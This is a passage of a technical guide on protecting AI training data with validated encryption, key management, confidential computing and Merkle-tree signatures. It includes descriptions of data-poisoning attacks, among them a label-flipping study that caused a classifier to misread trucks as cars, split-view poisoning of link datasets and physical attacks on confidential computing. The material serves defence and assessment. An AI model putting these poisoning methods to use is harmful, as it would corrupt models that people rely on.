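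Six of the eight software certificates date from November 2026. For almost a year and a half after the sheet appeared, organisations that wanted to follow its advice with validated software could choose from at most two of them. Hardware buyers had some choice by the summer. ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation* reports a Level 3 HSM, certificate 5450, whose validation includes ML-DSA.

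Even if a module's certificate covers an algorithm, programs may not be able to use it yet. When version 1.26.0 of the Go module first shipped, it contained ML-DSA, but ordinary Go programs could not call it. Commercial products can take even longer. Hurst explains that a manufacturer may have built its own copy of OpenSSL into a program, so updating OpenSSL on the server does not affect that program. The customer has to wait for the manufacturer to release a new build.

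This does not delay encryption of the shards, since cryptographers expect AES-256 to resist quantum computers. An owner who needs validated signatures today can use a conventional algorithm and sign the corpus again with ML-DSA when her products support it.

### Flaws in validated modules

A FIPS 140-3 module can have a known vulnerability while its certificate is still valid. The certificate for OpenSSL's older module, version 3.1.2, runs until March 2030. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider*, the project's list of known vulnerabilities, includes a flaw in how this module makes ECDSA signatures, a common conventional kind. Signing time depends slightly on secret values, so an attacker who measures enough signatures precisely might work out the private key.

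OpenSSL advises against using the module for ECDSA signatures where an attacker could be running code in the same data centre. An organisation that signs its shards on a rented cloud machine may well share the data centre with other customers. A customer who recovered the signing key could alter a shard and give it a valid signature.

OpenSSL fixed the flaw in later versions, such as 3.1.8, but certificate 4985 covers only 3.1.2. Until a fixed version is validated, vendors can either ship the fix without validation or keep shipping validated code with a known flaw. Customers who can switch to certificate 5586, from November 2026, no longer have to wait for a validated fix. That certificate covers version 3.5.9, which is newer than the fixes for every flaw that OpenSSL lists as affecting its FIPS modules. Both certificates are active, so a buyer can't tell from the status alone which one to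 prefer.

The same list includes 57 vulnerabilities from after the release of 3.1.2. OpenSSL marks only six of them as relevant to its FIPS modules, one of them only in version 3.6. The other 51 are not flaws in the validated modules, but many could still affect a program that uses the rest of OpenSSL, which the certificate does not cover.

Hardware has the same problem. Hurst's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, published on Unmitigated Risk, describes validated devices that rely on U-Boot, a program that starts the device and in some cases checks its firmware. Researchers at the security company Binarly found flaws in how U-Boot reads firmware files before and around the signature check, though the cryptography itself was sound. Hurst discloses that he advises Binarly, but his point does not depend on the company's products.

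Validation requirements have caused a security flaw in at least one product. According to 808bits, some YubiKey FIPS series security keys used partly predictable random numbers in 2019 because data from the required self-tests remained in memory. The consumer model did not have this problem.

Such cases are a good reason not to treat a certificate as proof of security, but a weaker reason to ignore certificates when buying. Most buyers cannot test whether a vendor has implemented AES correctly, and without validation they would have only the vendor's word. Even 808bits, which sharply criticizes how people use FIPS certificates, considers "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum. That rule applies only to choosing products. For an owner whose validated module has a known flaw, the best first step is usually to apply the vendor's workaround.

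### What an assessor should ask to see

NIST advises buyers to verify that a product either is a validated module or uses one. A letter stating that the product is "FIPS compliant" or uses "FIPS-approved algorithms" does not establish this. For the example corpus, an assessor should ask for:

- A list of every place where software or hardware encrypts, decrypts or signs the data, with the module that does it. This includes backups and network connections. One program can contain several copies of OpenSSL, so the name of the program is not enough.
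- The certificate number for each module. She should open the entry on NIST's site herself and check the status, sunset date, level and caveats.
- The security policy, together with output from the running system that shows the module's version and platform. With OpenSSL, the command `openssl list -providers` displays the version. If the policy lists 3.5.9 and the server reports 3.5.4, the certificate does not cover what is running.
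- The settings that put the module into approved mode, taken from the live system and not from an installation guide.
- The known vulnerabilities in that exact version and the owner's response to each. For OpenSSL 3.1.2, she should ask where ECDSA signing takes place and who else can run programs there.
- A written risk decision for any module that is historical or still waiting for a certificate, with the name of the person who accepted the risk and a date for replacing the module.

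## Encrypting the corpus in storage, in transit and during training

A validated module encrypts whatever the owner's software gives it, so the owner still has to decide what to encrypt, where to encrypt it, and who gets the keys. These decisions determine how many documents a thief can read with one stolen key, and whether anyone notices when an intruder alters a shard.

### Sorting the data and choosing a layer

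The first step is to classify the data by sensitivity. NSA and its partners ask organisations to do this and to match the encryption and access controls to each class. Suppose 4,500 of the example's shards hold public web text, 400 hold licensed books and 100 hold customers' conversations. A thief gains little from the web text beyond learning which pages the owner selected. Theft of the conversations could harm the people in them, so those shards need their own keys and fewer readers.

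The owner should sort documents by class before packing them into shards, because one private conversation among 200,000 web pages puts the whole shard in the stricter class. The agencies also advise giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input data. On a strict reading, training on those 100 shards would restrict all of the model's output.

The owner then chooses a layer.

| Layer | What it encrypts | Who can still read the data |
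|---|---|---|
| Drive | Everything on the device | Anyone with access to the files on the running server |
| File system | A volume or folder | The server's administrators, while the volume is unlocked |
| Object | Each shard | Programs with the shard's key, and the storage provider if its service does the encrypting |
| Record | Each document, or one field in it | Programs with the key for that document |

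"Encrypted at rest" can describe any of these rows. A cloud provider that encrypts shards as they arrive has received them in readable form and usually controls the machines that decrypt them. If the owner encrypts the shards before upload and keeps the keys elsewhere, the provider's staff see only ciphertext, the encrypted form of the data.

Owners can also combine layers. In the example, the owner could encrypt each shard before upload and turn on drive encryption on the training servers, where temporary files may contain decrypted text.

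### XTS mode raises no alarm

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and a mode of operation is the method for applying it to longer data. Most disk encryption uses XTS mode. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2010; NIST SP 800-38E) approved XTS for US federal use.

A disk stores data in sectors, typically of 4,096 bytes, or 256 AES blocks. As Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, define it, XTS encrypts block j of sector N in two steps:

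T = E₂(N) · αʲ

C = E₁(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the original block and C is the encrypted one. E₁ and E₂ are AES with two different keys, and ⊕ flips each bit of one value where the other has a 1. T is a mask that depends on the block's position, and multiplying by αʲ gives each block in the sector its own mask. The same sentence is therefore encrypted differently in two places on the disk. But writing it twice to the same place produces the same ciphertext, so someone who copies the disk every week can see which blocks changed.

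XTS mode splits its key into two AES keys of equal length, so AES-256 in XTS mode takes a 512-bit key. A product with a "256-bit XTS key" therefore uses AES-128, which falls short of the AES-256 that NSA's sheet recommends.

XTS output is exactly as long as the input, which suits disks with fixed-size sectors but leaves no room for a value that could reveal tampering. If an intruder flips one bit of an encrypted shard, the 16-byte block containing it decrypts to garbage, the rest of the shard decrypts normally, and the software reports no error. The intruder cannot choose what the garbage will be, but with a copy of the disk from January, the intruder could restore the January text by putting old sectors back in June. This could bring back a document that staff had removed.

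Whether this matters depends on the attacker. Brož and Sedláček distinguish someone who steals a drive once from someone who can reach the encrypted data repeatedly, as can happen with disk images in cloud storage. XTS suits the first case. IEEE, the engineering body that standardised XTS, has a separate standard for devices with room for a check value, such as tape drives, and it includes GCM mode.

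The rules on how much data one XTS key may protect are changing. A 2025 draft of the IEEE standard put the maximum between 2³⁶ and 2⁴⁴ blocks, or 1 to 256 TiB (a TiB is about 1.1 TB). The example corpus has about 2³⁸ blocks, so it would need several keys under the lowest maximum and one under the highest. The limit addresses the risk that two blocks have the same value after masking. An attacker who found such a pair, and could have text of their choice written to one block, could control what the other decrypts to. By Brož and Sedláček's formula, the example corpus has about a 1 in 3.5 quadrillion chance of containing such a pair.

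They question whether this risk justifies a change that would make most existing products non-compliant, and they note that the change does nothing against someone who only steals a drive. NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026) nevertheless announced a draft revision of SP 800-38E that adopts the finished IEEE standard and includes limits on data per key. Comments were due by 16 October 2026. Anyone buying encrypted drives for a large corpus should ask the vendor how the product will meet the new limits.

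### GCM mode and its limits

GCM adds an authentication tag, a value of up to 16 bytes that the software computes from the ciphertext and the key. On decryption, the software computes the tag again and returns the data if the two tags match, or an error if they don't. Dworkin (2007) specified GCM in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (NIST SP 800-38D), which is still in force. A single GCM encryption can cover about 64 GB, enough for a shard but not for the whole corpus.

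The tag can also cover unencrypted information, such as the shard's name and version number. Decryption then fails if an intruder swaps the files of shards 17 and 18. The intruder can still replace shard 17 with its January version and that version's tag. To detect this, the loading program must get the expected version number from a list that the intruder cannot edit.

Every GCM encryption also needs a nonce, a value, usually 12 bytes long, that the software must never use twice with the same key. If a nonce repeats, an attacker who sees both ciphertexts can probably work out the secret value used to compute the tags and forge new ones. An attacker who also knows the original text can replace it with any other text of the same length. This matters for web data because most of the original text is on public websites.

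Software often picks nonces at random. There are 2⁹⁶ possible 12-byte nonces, and after 2³² random choices the chance of a repeat is about 2⁻³³. Dworkin requires that chance to stay at or below 2⁻³², and therefore limits each key to 2³² encryptions, about 4.3 billion.

Encrypting each document separately uses up this allowance quickly. Encrypting the whole example corpus once takes a billion encryptions, so a single key runs out during the fifth pass. Re-encrypting the corpus after each monthly update would therefore exhaust the key in the fifth month. Decrypting documents during training uses none of the allowance, however many times a run reads each one.

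Each encryption also adds 28 bytes, 12 for the nonce and 16 for the tag. The table compares three ways to divide the corpus.

| Unit of encryption | Encryptions per pass | Added storage | Full passes per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document (5 KB) | 1 billion | 28 GB | 4 |
| Chunk (1 MB) | 5 million | 140 MB | 858 |
| Shard (1 GB) | 5,000 | 140 KB | 858,993 |

The 28 GB is only 0.56 per cent of the corpus, so the key limit is the bigger problem. Encrypting documents separately also reveals the length of each one, because GCM does not change it. Someone who knows the exact lengths of certain web pages could guess which of them are in the corpus.

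Encrypting whole shards makes the key limit irrelevant in practice, but the software can check the tag only after processing the full 1 GB. If the loader passes text to the training job as it decrypts, the job may train on altered documents before the check fails. Encrypting 1 MB chunks avoids this, provided each chunk's tag also covers the shard's name and the chunk's number, so that nobody can reorder the chunks unnoticed. The loader should also check the number of chunks against the expected total, in case some are missing from the end.

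Nonces can come from a counter instead of a random generator. Dworkin suggests a 4-byte number identifying the machine followed by an 8-byte counter, and exempts 12-byte nonces built this way from the 2³² limit. But the counter must never repeat a value under the same key. If an engineer restores a virtual machine from last week's snapshot, its counter returns to last week's value, and the next encryptions repeat old nonces unless the software switches to a new key.

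NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports complaints at two workshops that the limit on encryptions per key forces heavy users to change keys too often. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider version of GCM with a limit of 2⁶⁴ encryptions per key. It also confirms that the revised standard will no longer allow tags shorter than 12 bytes, so an owner who already uses the full 16-byte tag will not have to change its length. The revision still had no draft text in June 2026, so the 2007 limits apply.

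Encryption speed rarely matters when choosing between these options. Current server processors have built-in AES instructions, and 1 GB per second is a cautious estimate for one core in GCM mode. At that rate, one core would encrypt the 5 TB in about 83 minutes, and 16 cores would take about five minutes if the disks were fast enough. The command `openssl speed -evp aes-256-gcm` measures the actual speed on a particular machine.

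### Why a valid tag does not identify the writer

Suppose Ana encrypts shard 17, and Ben runs the training job that decrypts it. Ben's job needs the key Ana used, so it can also encrypt. If Ben rewrites 300 documents and encrypts the shard again, his version has a valid authentication tag. A later user can tell that somebody with the key produced the shard, but not whether it was Ana, Ben or an intruder on Ben's machine. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft revision of its general guidance on keys, warns that an adversary can use a leaked key to encrypt false information.

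An administrator can set the key-management system to let Ben's job request existing keys but not create new ones. Once the job has the key for shard 17, however, it can still encrypt an altered shard with that key. Giving the job read-only access to the storage is more effective, because the job then cannot save the altered shard there. The owner needs digital signatures to show who wrote the data.

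### Generating, wrapping and rotating keys

With one key for the whole corpus, a single leak would expose a billion documents. With one key per shard, a leak exposes about 200,000, but the owner has 5,000 keys to protect. Envelope encryption makes this manageable by encrypting the keys themselves:

1. The encryption program obtains a new random 256-bit data key for the shard from its validated module.
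2. It encrypts the shard with the data key.
3. It sends the data key to an HSM, which encrypts it under a master key that never leaves the device. This is called wrapping.
4. It stores the wrapped key next to the shard and erases the unwrapped one from memory.
5. When a training job needs the shard, it sends the wrapped key to the HSM. The HSM checks the job's permission, logs the request and returns the data key.

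The 5,000 data keys take up 160 KB before wrapping. To rotate the master key, the HSM unwraps each data key and wraps it again under a new master key, so the 5 TB corpus does not need to be re-encrypted. NIST published its key-wrapping standard in 2012 and announced plans to revise it in *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2026).

Rotating the master key does not help once data keys have leaked. If an intruder has obtained the key for shard 17, the owner has to encrypt the shard again under a new data key. This protects only the new copy, and the intruder can still read any old copy he took. An owner should therefore rotate the master key on a schedule and replace the data keys whenever there is reason to think someone has misused them.

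An intruder who takes over an account that may unwrap keys can get every data key by sending the HSM 5,000 ordinary requests, without extracting the master key. The HSM's log is the best place to notice this. A training run might make 5,000 requests when it starts, so the same number on a Sunday with no run scheduled is reason to investigate. NIST recommends recording every access to an unwrapped key and preventing people from seeing such keys. The draft describes an undetected leak as the worst kind.

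The owner can also lose keys. If the only HSM with the master key fails, the wrapped keys become useless and nobody can decrypt the corpus, even though all 5,000 files are intact. The owner needs a second HSM with the same master key, preferably at another site, and should test it by decrypting a shard. NIST also asks for a written recovery plan with an inventory of every key, the people to notify and the method for replacing keys.

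### Erasing data by destroying its key

If every copy of a shard is encrypted, destroying the only key makes them all unreadable, including those on off-site backup tapes. This method, called cryptographic erasure, takes moments, whereas overwriting 5 TB takes hours.

Deleting encrypted data by destroying its keys is easy to get wrong when the keys are wrapped. Suppose a court orders the owner to delete 40 documents, each in a different shard. Staff decrypt the 40 shards, remove the documents, encrypt the shards under new data keys and delete the old wrapped keys. But last month's backup contains both the old shards and the old wrapped keys, and the HSM can still unwrap those keys. Anyone with access to the backup and the HSM can therefore recover the deleted documents.

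One solution is to rotate the master key after the deletion. The HSM wraps only the current data keys under the new master key, and the owner then destroys the old master key in every HSM and every HSM backup. After that, nobody can open the old wrapped keys in the backup. Staff first have to check that no backup they still need depends on the old master key.

Erasure also depends on control over the key. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) announced new guidance on how to destroy keys and when this method may be acceptable for keys managed outside the storage device. If a cloud provider manages the master key, the owner has to trust the provider to destroy every copy. Destroying a key also does not erase already decrypted data, such as a temporary file on a training server, or what a model has memorised.

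### Moving shards across a network

A shard that the owner encrypted before upload stays encrypted in transit, but data keys, file names and commands also cross the network, as may documents that a training server has already decrypted. TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, protects all of this traffic. The designers of XTS intended it only for storage, so it can't replace TLS.

When a training server opens a TLS connection, the storage server presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties the server's name to a public key. The training server checks the certificate, and the two machines agree on new keys for that connection. They then send the data in small pieces, usually with a GCM tag on each, and close the connection if a tag is wrong. The current version, TLS 1.3, builds its nonces from a counter, and NIST plans to state explicitly in the revised GCM standard that it approves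 this method.

Configuration errors can undo the protection. An engineer who cannot get a certificate to work may switch off the check as a temporary fix, after which the job will accept data from any machine that poses as the storage server. TLS also protects data only until the connection ends. In many data centres it ends at a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers, and the data continues from there unencrypted unless someone sets up a second encrypted connection. If the training server must also present a certificate, a stolen password alone is not enough to open the storage.

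NSA's sheet recommends TLS "with AES-256 or post-quantum encryption", but the two protect different parts of the connection. AES-256 encrypts the data and should withstand quantum computers, but the two machines usually agree on the AES key by a conventional method that a quantum computer could break. An eavesdropper could record the transfer now and decrypt it years later. For the licensed books and customers' conversations, which may still be sensitive then, the owner should use AES-256 with a quantum-resistant method of agreeing on keys, such as ML-KEM.

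### Data in use

Confidential computing is designed to stop a server's administrators from reading the documents that a training job has decrypted in memory. The processor isolates a protected area, often a whole virtual machine, and encrypts its memory with keys that the administrators and the host operating system cannot obtain. Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs, the chips that perform most of the computation in training, with its H100 generation. The protected virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange.

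The owner also needs to know that the protected area is genuine and runs the right software. For this, the hardware produces a signed report on its firmware and loaded software, a step called attestation. The key-management system checks the report and releases the data keys only if it matches an approved configuration. An administrator who starts an altered copy of the training program on the same machine receives no keys. If key release doesn't depend on attestation, an owner who uses confidential computing can still send keys to an unprotected machine.

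Encrypting the traffic between GPUs slows training more than encrypting the documents does. Suppose several GPUs train a model with 7 billion parameters, each holding a full copy, and together process 4 million tokens per step, or about 16 MB of text. After each step, every GPU has to send the others corrections to the parameters. At two bytes per parameter, these take up at least 14 GB, almost 900 times as much data as the text. Encrypting and checking all of this can slow training considerably. The slowdown is much smaller on one GPU, or where the hardware encrypts the links between GPUs at full speed. Slowdowns measured on a finished model answering questions are a poor guide to training, which involves far more of this traffic. An owner should time a few hundred steps of her own job with and without the protection before committing to it.

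Since 2025, researchers have also shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat some of this protection by placing a small circuit between the processor and its memory modules to observe or redirect the traffic. The affected processors encrypt memory much as XTS encrypts a disk, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. In some of these attacks, researchers used the repeated ciphertext to recover secret keys, including keys that sign attestation reports. With a signing key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one. Because the key-management system checks the processor's report before releasing data keys, this also endangers jobs on GPUs that nobody has tampered with.

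These attacks require a person to open the server, and chip makers generally do not promise protection against that. Confidential computing is useful against a cloud provider's remote administrators and intruders who have taken over the host system, but much less so against a technician with time alone in the server room. The owner still has to check who can enter that room.

### Where encryption stops helping

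Encryption protects data on a compromised system only if the compromised part never has the key or the decrypted text. A storage server can meet that condition, but a training job has to read the documents, so an intruder who controls the job can read them too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 sheet, claims that encryption protects data "even if the system on which the data is processed has been compromised", which is true only under that condition.

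Encryption does little against authorised users, because the software decrypts the data for them. An engineer whose work requires the customers' conversations can copy them to her laptop, and only access rules and logs limit what she can do. Encryption reliably protects the data from people who have the files but not the keys, such as someone who buys a discarded drive, an eavesdropper on the network or a backup operator.

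A document poisoned before encryption still gets a valid GCM tag and would also pass a later hash check. Encryption can make such documents harder to find, because scanning software needs readable text. The owner should either scan the documents before encrypting them or give the scanner its own logged access to the keys.

### Evidence for an assessor

An assessor can learn more from following one shard than from reading an encryption policy. She should ask staff to trace shard 17 from acceptance to the GPU and point out every place where its text is readable, including temporary folders, caches and error logs. Then she should ask to see:

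- **The mode and key length at each layer**, taken from the running systems. For AES-256, an XTS key has 512 bits.
- **The nonce method.** With random nonces, the owner should know how many encryptions each key has performed. With counters, she should be able to explain what happens after someone restores a machine from a snapshot.
- **A tampering test.** Staff change one byte in a copy of a GCM-encrypted shard and try to load it. The load should fail, and the failure should reach a person who will investigate.
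- **The HSM's permissions and log.** The assessor can compare the unwrapping requests of one month with that month's training schedule and ask about any that don't match.
- **A recovery and a deletion.** Staff decrypt a shard using only the backup HSM. They then try to open an old backup of a shard whose key they claim to have destroyed, and this should fail.
- **A connection test.** The training job should refuse to connect to a storage server with an invalid certificate.
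- **The attestation rule**, if the owner relies on confidential computing. Staff start the job with an unapproved version of its software, and the key-management system should refuse to release the keys.

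## Hashing and signing the corpus, and checking it before training

A training job that has the key to decrypt a shard can also encrypt a false one, but it cannot forge a digital signature. If Ana signs the example corpus at acceptance, a training job can reject every document her signature does not cover.

She does not have to sign a billion documents one by one. The usual procedure is:

1. A program computes the SHA-256 hash of each document, together with its label if it has one.
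2. The program lists the hashes in a manifest and combines them into a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value, the root, depends on every document beneath it.
3. Ana signs a short statement containing the root, the name of the corpus, a version number, the number of documents and the date.
4. She publishes the signed statement in an append-only log, where nobody can change or remove an old entry without others noticing.
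5. When a training run starts, the loading program checks her signature. It then hashes the documents again as it loads them and compares the results with the manifest.
6. If a hash differs, the program stops the run and alerts a person.

The program should hash the decrypted, uncompressed text. Encrypting a shard under a new key or compressing it with newer software changes the stored file but not the documents in it, so checking hashes of the stored files would trigger a false alarm each time.

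Hashing whole shards is simpler, and the 5,000 hashes would take up only 160 KB, but a mismatch would show only that something among 200,000 documents had changed. The owner can check both whole shards and individual documents by building a small tree for each shard and another tree over the 5,000 shard roots.

### One changed label in a tree of four records

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) uses a Merkle tree to protect traffic recordings. Each leaf, a hash in the bottom row of the tree, covers a clip's identifier, its label, and the hashes of its sound file and the file of features that the model learns from.

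Suppose the dataset has only four clips and each hash has only two digits. The program computes each hash above the bottom row by multiplying the left-hand value below it by 3 and the right-hand value by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits.

```
                    33  (root, signed by Ana)
                 /      \
              42          01
            /    \      /    \
          41      17  82      65
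        clip 1  clip 2  clip 3  clip 4
         car     car    truck   tram
```

The 42 comes from 3 × 41 + 7 × 17 = 242. Now an intruder changes the label of clip 3 from "truck" to "car". This changes its leaf from 82 to 50, the value above it from 01 to 05, and the root from 33 to 61. Ana signed 33, so the check fails. The left half of the tree is unchanged, so a program that compares the old and new trees from the top down can skip it and soon finds clip 3.

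Two-digit hashes would be useless, because the intruder could easily find a false record that leaves the root at 33. With SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to do this. The program also has to mark where each field in a leaf ends. If it joined the identifier and the label without a marker, clip 12 with label 3 and clip 1 with label 23 would both start with "123".

A hash tree also lets someone check one record without having the others. With clip 3, the leaf hash of clip 4 (65) and the left-hand hash (42), they can compute the root and compare it with the one Ana signed. The two hashes are called an inclusion proof.

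### Choosing what to sign, and with which algorithm

NIST standardised two quantum-resistant signature algorithms, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024. The table compares a mid-strength version of each with Ed25519, a common conventional algorithm.

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | One signature per document in the example corpus | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 64 GB | Existing tools; a quantum computer could forge it |
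| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 3.3 TB | Manifests and everyday revisions |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-192s | 48 bytes | 16,224 bytes | 16.2 TB | A few signatures that must last for decades |

Signing each of a billion documents with ML-DSA-65 would add 3.3 TB of signatures to a 5 TB corpus. If the documents are hashed into a tree and only its root is signed, the owner stores 32 GB of leaf hashes and one 3,309-byte signature. The tree has 30 levels above the leaves, so an inclusion proof takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Software can compute a proof from the stored leaf hashes on request.

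When each version of the corpus has only one signature, the signature's size hardly matters, and the owner can choose an algorithm by other criteria. ML-DSA depends on the difficulty of certain lattice problems, which cryptographers have studied for less time than hash functions. SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions, which the Merkle tree already relies on, so it adds no new kind of risk. It signs much more slowly, but that is not a problem when the owner signs one root a month. Owners of US national security systems have less choice, because NSA's rules for those systems specify the largest version of ML-DSA, whose signatures take 4,627 bytes.

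Few validated modules offer either algorithm so far, which is a practical reason to start with a conventional signature. Dahme warns that waiting to adopt them is risky because an attacker could save today's signed manifests and forge provenance records once he has a quantum computer. A dated log entry reduces this risk, since a forgery made in 2040 would have no entry from 2026.

### What a log adds, and the state of Sigstore

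Without a log, an intruder who controls both the storage and the signing key could replace the whole history of the corpus. A log forces the intruder to add an entry that everyone can see. Many logs are themselves Merkle trees, so anyone who saved the log's root last week can request a short proof that this week's log still contains all of last week's entries in the same order.

An append-only log works only if someone outside the owner's control keeps a copy of its root. Dahme suggests a git repository as one possible log, but an administrator can rewrite its history if it is on the company's own server. The operator of an outside log could also show different versions to different people, so independent parties need to compare the roots they receive.

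Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, provides such a log. The signer logs in through an identity provider, and Sigstore ties the signature to that identity and records both in the log (Gan and Ghodsi, *Sentry*, 2025). The signed file lists each item with its hash, so it can describe a dataset as well as a program.

Signing is more advanced for models than for datasets. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which hosts Sigstore, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in 2025. The tool signs a list of the files in a folder, so an engineer could use it to sign a folder of 5,000 shards. But datasets appear to have no comparable convention, for example on whether a record's hash should cover its label. Gan and Ghodsi add that model publishers on the hosting site Hugging Face may supply a checksum for each file, but users have no certain way to verify what the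 publishers state.

An owner who needs to follow NSA's advice should also check which algorithm a tool uses. Gan and Ghodsi's software signs with ECDSA, which does not resist quantum computers.

### Checking the data as it loads

The loading program should hash each shard after reading it into memory, and pass on its documents only if the hash matches the recorded one. If a program instead checks all 5,000 shards at nine o'clock and the training job starts reading them at ten, an intruder has an hour to change a shard that has already passed. Hashing a 1 GB shard at load time delays its first document by about a second.

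A failing disk can also cause a mismatch. The change suggests a hardware fault if it is a single flipped bit rather than a rewritten sentence. Staff can compare the shard with a backup and, if the backup matches the signed tree, restore the shard from it. They should still follow the advice of NSA and its partners to stop the run and audit the database, because other shards may also have been altered.

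Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to do these checks on the GPU. They note that a model with 1.6 billion parameters takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. For SHA-3, their fastest method was up to 269 times as fast as the processor. For SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions to compute, it was at most 30 times as fast on the same GPU and about 52 times as fast on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

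Training jobs read records in random order, but a Merkle tree's root hash depends on order, so their method for datasets uses a lattice hash instead, which adds up the hashes of the records. The total is the same in any order, and staff who delete a record can subtract its hash without processing the rest. If the records come from several suppliers, the program keeps a separate total for each and checks it against that supplier's signature.

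The tests used 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts. With small batches, checking on an ordinary processor took 41 per cent of the loading time for images and 76 per cent for texts. With Sentry, it took 13 and 5 per cent. Increasing the number of suppliers from one to 128 raised the checking time by only 15 per cent. The images total about 150 MB, and the example corpus is more than 30,000 times that size.

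The design has some weaknesses:

- The total is complete only after the job has read every record, so the model may already have trained on a false one when the check fails.
- By Gan and Ghodsi's description, the hash of an image covers its pixels but not its label, so changing a label would go unnoticed.
- An attacker who can change thousands of records at once can look for changes whose hashes add up to the old total. Such totals therefore need to be much longer than ordinary hashes. The Facebook library that Sentry follows offers totals of 2,048 bytes, but Sentry uses 64, which looks too short to stop a well-equipped attacker.

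Hashing a text corpus probably doesn't require a GPU. A training step of 4 million tokens uses 16 MB of text, which one CPU core can hash in a twentieth of a second even at the slow rate in Gan and Ghodsi's example, about 330 MB per second. A large model's training step usually takes several seconds. GPU hashing is more useful for images, video and the models themselves.

### A signature on poisoned data verifies

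If Ana signs a corpus that already contains 250 poisoned documents, their hashes become leaves in the hash tree like any others, and every later check of her signature succeeds. Using a stronger algorithm or checking more often would not detect the poisoned documents.

An attacker may need to change very few labels. Dahme took a dataset of about 9,600 sound clips of vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, changed 48 labels from "truck" to "car", and trained a small model on the result. On average over three runs, the model mistook 95.7 per cent of the trucks in the test set for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent. Dahme points out that overall accuracy can never fall by more than the attacked class's share of the data, and trucks make up less than 3 per cent of the clips.

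These results need some caution. There were only about 182 truck clips to train on, so the 48 changes affected about a quarter of them. A model that always answered "car" would be right about 84 per cent of the time, and this one did little better. Its accuracy should also have fallen by two or three points if it had previously recognised most trucks. Either it was already getting many of them wrong for some other reason, or the reported figures are not quite consistent.

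Dahme proposes that each stage of the pipeline sign its output and that the next stage check the signature before using the output. This would detect edits made to the label file after the labelling stage signs it. But Dahme's list of possible attackers includes a compromised labelling contractor, who can change the labels before signing them. According to the paper's table, measuring accuracy separately for each class would reveal the changed labels, so Dahme's claim that hashes and signatures are the only reliable defences is too strong.

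The owner should therefore search the data for poison before signing it, which is the order NSA's sheet gives. If she signs the data both on arrival and after curation, she can later find out whether a suspicious document came from outside or from her own scripts. If somebody discovers the 250 documents a year later, the signed manifests show exactly which versions of the corpus contain them.

### Hashes for lists of web addresses

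When a dataset consists of links, NSA and its partners want users to check each file against the curator's hash as they download it and to discard any that don't match. This stops split-view poisoning, because the new owner of a lapsed domain cannot make a different image that matches the original hash. The hashes for a list of 400 million images take up about 13 GB.

A strict hash check produces many false alarms. A website that resizes its pictures or saves them in a newer format changes every hash without changing what a person sees. Suppose such harmless changes affect 40 per cent of a list of 400 million images within a few months. A strict check would then discard 160 million images. Even if an attacker had also replaced 40,000 images, only about one failure in 4,000 would be due to poisoning.

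The loss may also be uneven, because active websites probably change their pictures more often than abandoned ones. Using perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes a picture, would keep more of the data. But an attacker can design a harmful picture to have the same perceptual hash as a harmless one, so perceptual hashes work better for sorting files that fail the check than for accepting files.

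NSA's sheet suggests that curators periodically download the files again and remove or review any link whose content has changed. This reduces failures for later users. A curator with enough storage and the necessary rights can avoid the problem by distributing the files instead of links.

### Revisions

Besides a signature from the person who makes each revision, NSA and its partners want every altered record stored as a new entry with a description of the change. (Temporary changes, such as cropping an image during a training run, are exempt.)

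If Ben deletes 40 documents after a legal complaint, he could sign a statement listing the old root, the new root, the changed documents and the complaint number. Each changed document affects at most 30 hashes above it, so the program computes about 1,200 new hashes instead of rebuilding the tree. It should replace each deleted document with a marker, because closing the gaps would move all the later documents.

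A second person compares the two trees and checks the differences against the complaint before adding her own signature. If Ben has also rewritten 300 other documents, she finds 340 changed leaves instead of 40.

### Old versions and stolen keys

Like GCM tags, signatures don't detect when an intruder has restored old data. If the intruder replaces the June corpus with the complete January version, including its manifest and signature, every check passes.

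To prevent this, an engineer can write the expected version number and root into the job's configuration and have a second person approve it. Or Ana can sign a daily note that names the current version and expires after 24 hours, so that the loading program rejects anything older. Researchers sometimes have good reason to train on an old version, such as repeating an experiment, but they should need explicit approval.

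A stolen signing key is more serious, because the thief can sign a corpus of his own. Keeping the key in an HSM stops him from copying it, but not from using it through Ana's account. If every version needs signatures from two people, he has to take over both accounts. The log also helps if Ana receives a message whenever an entry appears in her name, but if nobody watches it, it only helps investigators afterwards.

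After Ana's signing key is stolen, the owner has to decide which of her earlier signatures still count. The log's record of when each entry arrived is better evidence than the date inside a signed statement, because the thief can write any date. Staff can go back to the last entry from before the theft, check the corpus against its root and have Ana sign that root with a new key.

Sigstore reduces this risk by using each key for only a few minutes. But a thief who takes over the signer's login can get a new key, so the login needs as much protection as a long-lived key would.

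### An append-only record and a duty to delete

NSA's sheet recommends an append-only database "where feasible" and acknowledges that owners may need to delete old material. Owners can do both if the database contains only hashes. Staff can then erase a document from the shards and backups but keep its 32-byte leaf hash. The owner can still verify the old root and prove that the other documents have not changed.

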